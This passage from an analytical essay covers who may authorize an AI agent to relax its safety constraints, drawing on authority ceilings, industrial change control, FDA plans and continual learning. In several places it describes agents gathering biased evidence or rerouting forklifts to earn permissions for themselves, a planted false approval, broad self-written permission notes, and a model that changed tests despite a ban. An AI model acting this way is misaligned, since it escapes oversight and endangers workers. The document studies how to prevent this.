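AutoSpec expects labels to come from users who approve or reject an agent's actions. These users will probably report more false alarms, which interrupt their work, than misses, which may go unnoticed for months. Kim and colleagues' simulation didn't include this bias, because it passed every false alarm and every miss to LiSA.

Membrane gets its labels from a second language model during use. In Choi and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, replacing that model's verdicts with the correct ones changed the final F1 by at most 1.6 points. For SHE, GPT-5.5 proposed the edits and also judged whether the agent had behaved safely, so any blind spot would have affected both. The results on AgentHarm are more independent because a different model judged them. SHE's edits reduced that benchmark's harm score from 19.8% to 9.8%.

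Some labels depend on a choice about what the agent should be allowed to do. In one of SHE's cases, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app to their phone. The benchmark labeled installing it unsafe, so SHE learned to recommend apps and leave the installation to the user. Someone who wanted an agent to manage their phone would have labeled the same action safe, and SHE would have had no basis for forbidding it.

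### From one approval to a general exception

A manager may approve the deletion of one temporary file because it has a backup or because the project is over. AutoSpec isn't given the reason. It looks for the shortest condition that fits the reviewed cases, using only conditions its designers have defined. If one of them is "temporary file" and none is "has a backup", the exception will cover every temporary file. An agent's own notes can similarly lose the limits of a permission, but AutoSpec writes the broader permission into the rules themselves.

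*Agent Gym* (2026) describes a system that asks an expert to approve both a correction and the rule based on it. Before the expert sees a proposed rule, the system checks which other cases the rule would affect and adds conditions, such as a vendor's name or a range of amounts, to exclude cases it shouldn't cover. The system also records who approved the rule, when, and for which cases. If someone later questioned an exception for temporary files, such a record would show whether the expert had considered files without backups.

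### How a false label enters the rules

Choosing a better score doesn't help when reviewers label harmful sessions as safe. In the invented example, the exception caused five misses, which a score based on cost would have counted heavily. But if the reviewers had marked those five sessions safe because nobody had yet noticed that the files were irreplaceable, the original ban would seem to have raised 45 false alarms. The exception would remove 41 of them and cause no recorded misses, so F1 would rise from 0.81 to 0.98 and the recorded cost would fall from 45 euros to 4.

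Requiring several reports protects against occasional mistakes, which Kim and colleagues tested by reversing labels at random. But real mistakes often have a common cause. For example, a manager who approves every deletion without looking can supply all five reports that LiSA needs, and the formula treats them as independent evidence. Designers could reduce this risk by counting reports from the same person or incident only once.

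Choi and colleagues tested Membrane by corrupting its memory. When 20% of the entries described harmful requests as harmless, the share of harmful requests that got through rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, partly because the guard seldom retrieved the false entries. They did not test an attacker who also knows the guard's instructions and writes entries to exploit them.

### Why random test splits are not enough

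AutoSpec's test used a random 30% of sessions to represent future work. These sessions came from the same agents, tools and collections as the other 70%. If temporary folders held nothing valuable during those sessions, the exception for them would pass on both parts. The test couldn't show what would happen after a team began keeping its only copy of the month's results there.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how much this kind of test can overstate performance. The researchers used 18 datasets to train classifiers to detect malicious prompts. In one test they mixed the datasets before splitting them, and in another they held back a whole dataset at a time for testing. They scored each classifier by how reliably it ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones. Scores were 8.0 to 16.5 points higher with the mixed data, partly because the classifiers had learned features of particular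 datasets. *False Floors* (2026) avoids random splits for a similar reason and keeps related cases, such as those from one family of attacks, on the same side of the split.

Membrane reports a more demanding test than a random split. The test left one kind of jailbreak out of the guard's initial memory, then presented it as a stream of new requests, and the guard had to decide on each request before learning from it. Against persuasive disguises on AgentHarm, the share of harmful tasks that got through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while needless refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. This shows that Membrane can adapt to a new danger, but not whether it can safely drop a precaution when an old danger seems to have gone.

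Testing that would require sessions from before and after a change that removed some hazards and only seemed to remove others. Even then, the test would cover only the changes its designers had thought to include. For the file commands, engineers could depend less on such tests by writing a better exception, one that lets the agent delete a temporary file only after confirming that another copy exists. The rule would then still protect the team's results after those results moved to the temporary folder.

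## Who may authorize a relaxation

An exception that covers only backed-up files is safer than one that covers every temporary file, but someone still has to decide whether the agent may use it. That could be the agent itself, the user who gives it tasks, the operator that runs it, the developer that built it, an independent assessor or a regulator. At the forklift crossing, the user might be a shift supervisor who sends the robot on deliveries, and the operator is the warehouse company.

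| Who decides | Knowledge of the crossing | Time needed | Interest in the outcome | Responsibility for a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Camera footage and trip records | Seconds | Scores better with faster deliveries, if its designers reward speed | Can't pay damages or lose a license |
| User | Today's traffic and the drivers' habits | Minutes | Wants the deliveries done, but may be standing in the aisle | Depends on their role and instructions |
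| Operator | Floor plans, schedules and planned building work | Hours or days | Saves money on every skipped stop, but pays for accidents | Usually the most, as the employer |
| Developer | How the robot fails, here and at other sites | Weeks | Wants satisfied customers and no scandals | May be liable for defects |
| Independent assessor | Whatever it inspects | Weeks | Little, unless it hopes for more work from the operator | Mostly its reputation |
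| Regulator | Accident reports from many companies | Months or longer | Gets more blame for accidents than for delays | Rarely pays |

The agent has the footage, but it may not know that the managers will reopen the route on Monday. The managers know this, but they save money every time the robot skips a stop. A regulator gains nothing from faster deliveries, but it can't keep track of one crossing in one warehouse. This is a reason to have one party propose a relaxation and another judge the evidence for it.

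### Should the agent decide?

The agent has the most recent information and can act on it at once. At this crossing, though, relaxing the constraint quickly saves little. Waiting three days for approval costs 30 euros in needless stops, while a single collision costs 50,000. A quick decision matters more when caution is itself dangerous. For example, a car held to 40 miles per hour among much faster traffic can't wait for an engineer to review its speed limit.

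A better argument for discretion is that people stop reading requests that come too often. If the manager spent a minute approving each of the robot's 200 daily crossings, the approvals would take three hours and twenty minutes a day. Zhang and Zhang (2026) warn in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that narrow permissions can lead to repeated confirmation and consent fatigue. Asking too often can also weaken later checks. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, agents turned a user's complaints about such requests into overly broad permission notes.

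However, an agent rewarded for fast deliveries gains from dropping the stop, and it may also produce the evidence for dropping it. If it chooses when to watch the crossing, it may pick Sundays, when the crossing is quieter. Someone else can also manipulate the agent, perhaps by hiding a false approval in a delivery note. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent's competence at its job is not evidence that it can resist planted instructions.

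Like agents, people have a conflict of interest when they decide whether to relax a safety constraint, as the managers at Bhopal and NASA did. But a company can make its safety department review what its operations department wants. An agent that judges its own evidence has no such check, and adding a second model as the judge helps only if the two don't miss the same problems.

These arguments allow the agent some discretion. In most situations it can safely decide to stop more often, and it can relax a constraint itself if the company could accept the worst outcome. The company then needs a way to prevent the agent from extending that discretion.

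### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

An authority ceiling is a limit on an agent's permissions that no evidence from the agent can raise. In Zhang and Zhang's formal scheme, a user who grants authority to an agent fixes a ceiling $B$, the set of all effects the agent could ever have under the grant. The user also chooses a smaller set of permissions that are active at the start, and lists the changes to the agent or its task after which the grant can remain valid.

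Later, the agent's software may propose a different set of active permissions, $P_t^{\text{prop}}$. A monitor outside the agent's control removes anything above the ceiling:

$$P_t=P_t^{\text{prop}}\cap B$$

The agent can give up permissions at any time. To gain permissions below the ceiling $B$, it must present the kind of evidence the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user can change $B$.

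Zhang and Zhang prove that, however the agent changes, its protected effects stay within the ceilings that users have set. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The monitor checks every action that could have a protected effect.
- An action never does more than the monitor has verified that it requests.
- All active authority, including any that the agent passes on to other agents, lies within some user's ceiling.
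- The agent can't control the monitor.

For an action $a$ that the monitor allows in state $S_t$, let $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ be the effects that the monitor checked and $\mathrm{Eff}(S_t,a)$ the effects that actually occur. Then

$$\mathrm{Eff}(S_t,a)\subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a)\subseteq P_t\subseteq B$$

This argument does not depend on the quality of the evidence. Even an agent that forged all its evidence could obtain at most everything under the ceiling.

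Suppose the warehouse company grants an agent authority over deliveries for three months. The ceiling allows robots to skip the stop at the forklift crossing, but never the one at the canteen crossing, where people walk, no matter how many safe trips the robots have made. At first the robots must stop at both. Under the grant, they can skip the forklift stop once the camera has recorded seven working hours without a vehicle. If a forklift then appears, the agent can restore the stop without asking anyone.

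If the managers move the forklift route to the next aisle, the agent might propose dropping the old stop and adding a new one together. Its permissions would then be wider in the old aisle and narrower in the new one. Zhang and Zhang treat such a swap as an expansion, so the whole proposal, including the urgent new stop, has to wait for evidence. The agent should propose the new stop first, on its own, so that it takes effect immediately, and then ask to drop the old one.

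The theorem doesn't show that the robot will avoid collisions. The monitor can verify that a robot is about to enter the crossing, but not that the crossing will be clear of forklifts. If the seven quiet hours were misleading and the forklifts are still running, the robot stays within its ceiling while causing 10,000 euros of damage a day on average. A company should therefore put under the ceiling only what it could accept if all the agent's evidence were wrong. By that standard, skipping the stop belongs there only if some of the evidence comes from a source the agent can't influence.

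Zhang and Zhang describe how to find out which permissions an agent could obtain by itself. Their method starts with the agent's initial permissions, adds any permission for which the agent could produce the evidence using those, and repeats this with the enlarged set until nothing new appears. Suppose the warehouse agent also schedules the forklifts. It can send them elsewhere for seven hours, after which the crossing will have been quiet long enough to satisfy the evidence rule. The agent might do this with no intent to deceive, just because it found a faster schedule. If the grant also requires the manager to sign a statement that the route has closed, the agent can't drop the stop until the manager signs. No program can do this calculation exactly in every case, but designers can still make every way of obtaining a dangerous permission depend on something the agent can't control.

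The same reasoning applies to companies that let agents earn more autonomy through a good record. Zhang and Zhang accept this arrangement below a fixed ceiling. But if the last stage removes the ceiling, the company's guarantee is only as strong as that stage, because the agent may be able to reach it through its own conduct.

### Changes that end a permission

Under this scheme, a grant can also stop being valid when the agent asks for nothing new. The monitor suspends it after any change that the user didn't allow for in advance. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change to watch for, shown here with examples from the warehouse:

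| Kind of change | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The company switches the agent to a new model | Test it again, and continue only if the grant allows such a switch |
| Capability | The agent gains control of the loading doors | Recalculate its permissions, then reduce them or request a new grant |
| Delegation | The agent hands night deliveries to a second agent | Limit the second agent to what that job needs |
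| Task or phase | The agent moves from planning routes to sending robots out | Check permissions before the new phase begins |
| Trust context | Text from a supplier's email enters the agent's permanent notes | Track where the text came from and review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | An update turns off the camera's log | Stop, and leave the repair to someone with higher authority |

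A move to a new phase is easy to miss because the agent and its tools stay the same. For example, when a coding agent goes from testing software on its own computer to publishing it, its mistakes start to affect other people.

Permissions also tend to rise to the maximum allowed, because the evidence that once justified them stays on record. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. That wouldn't work at the crossing, where a robot that skips the stop 200 times a day would keep its permission even if the last camera check were a month old. The permission needs to expire with the evidence, as it does in TVSafeOpt.

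Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often agents outgrow their grants or how often a monitor would suspend one needlessly. They also leave the user to choose the ceiling, though a high one makes the theorem less useful and a low one interrupts useful work.

### Evidence of usefulness and permission to adopt

After a month without the stop, the agent could report faster deliveries and no collisions. Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish such evidence from permission to adopt the change in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey published in October 2026. Their model of a self-updating agent scores how useful an update appears and has a separate condition for whether the system may adopt it. They write that a successful update "has evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse."

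Without this separation, a high score can make up for a missing approval. The measure of usefulness may also omit what the constraint protects. For example, removing the stop would improve delivery times just as much if the stop were still necessary.

Chen and colleagues add that meeting the adoption condition shows only that an update complies with the controls someone wrote into that condition. If nobody thought of automatic carts, a proposal to drop the stop can pass every check and still be dangerous. So a gate such as Evidence-Governed Evolution depends on the authority and knowledge of whoever sets its requirements.

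They also distinguish permission to store information from permission to act on it. An agent may keep a note that the manager once let a robot through without treating the note as approval for later trips. Similarly, an agent in Wei and colleagues' framework may rewrite its own internal checks but can't modify the final assessment that determines whether a revision succeeded. The framework also allows for human approval before a revision takes effect.

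### Change control in chemical plants

Other industries have long had procedures for changing safeguards. In the United States, employers that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals must follow a workplace-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, published in the eCFR, the online edition of the country's federal regulations. Its section on management of change requires written procedures for changing chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures or facilities. Before any such change, the procedures must address:

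- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who must authorize it

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. Under the rule's guidance, replacing a steel valve with a brass one needs an evaluation because it can affect operating procedures. By analogy, a new language model in an old agent is rarely a replacement in kind, even if it connects to the same tools.

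The rule covers methyl isocyanate, the chemical stored at Bhopal, in quantities of 250 pounds or more. At a plant under this rule, managers would have to document why they were turning off a refrigeration unit and how that would affect safety. The guidance also covers changes to alarms, so raising the temperature alarm's threshold would need a review.

That guidance, which is not mandatory, suggests different levels of approval for different changes. For a minor, well-understood change, an authorized person can review a checklist. A complex change may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The guidance also warns that temporary changes have caused catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets and monitors a time limit, after which staff should restore the original equipment and procedures.

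Unlike Zhang and Zhang's scheme, the chemical rule doesn't exempt tightening. A stricter setting is still a change and can create a new hazard, such as when a robot stops in an aisle where other vehicles follow close behind. Giving up permission to delete files is harmless, but giving up a permission while a machine is moving is less reliably so. Plant operators can still adjust pressures and temperatures within approved limits without a new review.

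The rule's weakness is that it lets the employer, who may profit from a change, decide who must approve it. It requires a compliance audit at least every three years, but a dangerous change could be in place for most of that time before an auditor saw it.

### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices generally need authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that uses AI, this could mean a new application each time the manufacturer retrains a model. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in the device's application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

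The plan has three parts under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and its August 2025 reissue. A description of modifications lists the specific changes. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance and release the update. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce those risks.

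FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For a program that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, the plan might include retraining on new images from the same kinds of patients to improve accuracy, or accepting images from a new model of X-ray machine. It might also let the manufacturer offer the program for a particular group of patients, such as older adults, after retraining on more data from that group. A plan can't change the device's intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't use it to turn the program into a test for a different disease.

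Software may make some of these updates automatically. The FDA considers such plans case by case and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic changes. A plan can also allow a device to adapt differently at different hospitals if it describes the local conditions that justify the differences.

If an update fails the plan's criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal. Changing the plan itself generally requires another FDA review, so a manufacturer can't use an approved plan to expand its own authority to make changes.

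A warehouse could have a similar plan. The company and an outside safety engineer might agree in advance that once a camera the agent doesn't control has shown no vehicles for seven hours, robots may slow down instead of stopping. The robots would have to resume stopping as soon as any vehicle appeared. The plan would exclude the canteen crossing and new kinds of vehicle. The agent could then act quickly on local information because people had already decided what it could do in response.

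Such a plan could also have covered the mine pump, whose control software weakened the high-water rule without anyone's approval. Engineers could have specified beforehand that the pump must stay off when methane is present, even if the water is high. But advance approval works only for conflicts that people foresee, and automatic repair is most useful for those they don't.

### Rules that AI developers let others adjust

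Companies that make language models now publish documents that separate adjustable rules from fixed ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) contains fixed root-level rules and defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean businesses that build products on its models, so the warehouse company would be one.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. The few fixed rules are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping a user make a bomb. Users can override defaults, so if a user asks the model to make fun of them, it should generally comply despite its default against abusive language.

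Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the company keeps "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviors that Claude models should never engage in. For other behaviors, it mostly explains its reasons, because fixed rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

This flexibility doesn't make Claude the final authority. When its aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic asks for this because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about agents that learn after release, quotes Anthropic as saying it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with the constitution after genuine reflection. Claude can therefore object to a rule without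 changing it.

Neither company's fixed rules would cover a requirement to stop at one warehouse crossing. The operator sets most local safety constraints and can write them into the agent's instructions and later remove them. The operator therefore still needs its own procedure for changing constraints within the limits set by the published rules.

Writing a rule down also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *Claude's Constitution*, by Anthropic, acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match the document's ideals. A model can also find reasons to break a rule it has read, as Sonnet-5 did with the ban on changing tests. Zhang and Zhang's theorem requires a monitor that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model concludes about the rule.

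### Approval tiers

An operator can save people's attention for the decisions that need it by setting approval levels according to how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. One possible arrangement is:

| If the relaxation is a mistake | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, easy to undo | Deleting a temporary file that has a backup | The agent, under a rule the operator has approved |
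| Minor harm, permanent | Deleting the only copy of an old delivery list | The user |
| Serious harm, possible to undo | Changing the stock records for the whole warehouse | A manager, after a test of the backup |
| Serious harm, permanent | Skipping a stop where a collision could kill someone | The operator and an independent safety engineer, if anyone |

The agent shouldn't decide which row applies, since it could avoid a review by calling a change minor. "Easy to undo" also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody opens the deleted file for two months, the loss is permanent.

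Small changes can add up. Six approved cuts of half a second each would eliminate a three-second wait at the crossing, even though no reviewer agreed to eliminate it. The tier should therefore depend on the total change since the last full review, for the same reason that Lonkar compares each new version of an agent with a fixed reference.

### Expiry, rollback and emergency tightening

Since camera evidence about a closed route stays valid for less than a day, the manager would have to renew the permission every morning and would soon be signing out of habit. The manager could instead approve the renewal rule for three months and let fresh camera evidence renew the permission each day. The stop would apply again if either the evidence or the three-month approval expired.

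Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a change goes wrong. It is easiest when the change is separate from everything else. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) finds that robots increasingly adapt after release through small, reversible modules that leave the main model's settings unchanged. It also finds that existing systems don't explicitly prevent updates from removing safety-critical abilities, so a team may learn what an update erased only after something goes wrong.

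Restoring a rule doesn't repair the damage done in the meantime, and the bad change may continue to have effects. Suppose the agent drops the stop for a week, during which it writes a note that the crossing is safe and copies the note to a second agent. Putting the stop back leaves both notes in place. Chen and colleagues report little evidence on how well systems repair what a bad update leaves behind, or on whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning. A rollback plan should therefore cover the notes, rules and copies that came from the change.

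Tightening a constraint in an emergency should need much less approval than relaxing one. Wrongly skipping the stops is a thousand times worse than making them needlessly, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance that forklifts are back justifies restoring them. Any worker in the aisle should be able to restore them. If stopping could itself cause an accident, the company should choose a safe response beforehand, such as sending robots by the detour.

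An emergency stop needs a review date too, or it can become another precaution whose reason nobody remembers. But the stop should stay in place after that date until someone has checked the crossing. Letting it lapse automatically would relax the constraint without evidence.

### When the agent keeps learning

An approval also depends on what the agent was like when someone tested it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses the example of a coding assistant. Its test results remain valid until the next version if the developer releases the model with its internal settings frozen, but they gradually become outdated if the model keeps updating those settings as people use it.

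The assistant might begin by refusing to help attack computer systems. Some users object, many of them truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may come to refuse less often, although nobody attacked it or decided to relax the rule. This erosion is like the robot forgetting to avoid the crossing, and it weakens the behavior that the original approval relied on.

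The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats this kind of learning as different from memory because a stored document is easier to delete than something in a model's settings. But tests can go out of date with either. An assessor who tested Sonnet-4.6 on Liang and colleagues' scenarios without notes would have underestimated its rate of unsafe actions with notes by a factor of 160, although the model was the same.

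Testing an agent with realistic memories is hard because, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out, a tester can fill a memory with as much text as months of use would produce but can't easily reproduce the chains of cause and effect behind it. The essay favors updates that people can read and that can move the agent only so far from the version that passed its tests. An agent that learns from everything it does may also learn to pass the tests if it is constantly retested.

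The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, logging what it learns and limiting how long each evaluation stays valid. For the warehouse, the approval to skip the stop could name the model, notes and tools that the assessor tested, and lapse when one of them changes in a way that matters. Making it lapse after every change would be simpler, but an agent that writes a note after each delivery would need a new approval before the next one. The company could allow notes about addresses and opening hours without a new test, but require one after any note about permissions, forklifts or when to ask for help.
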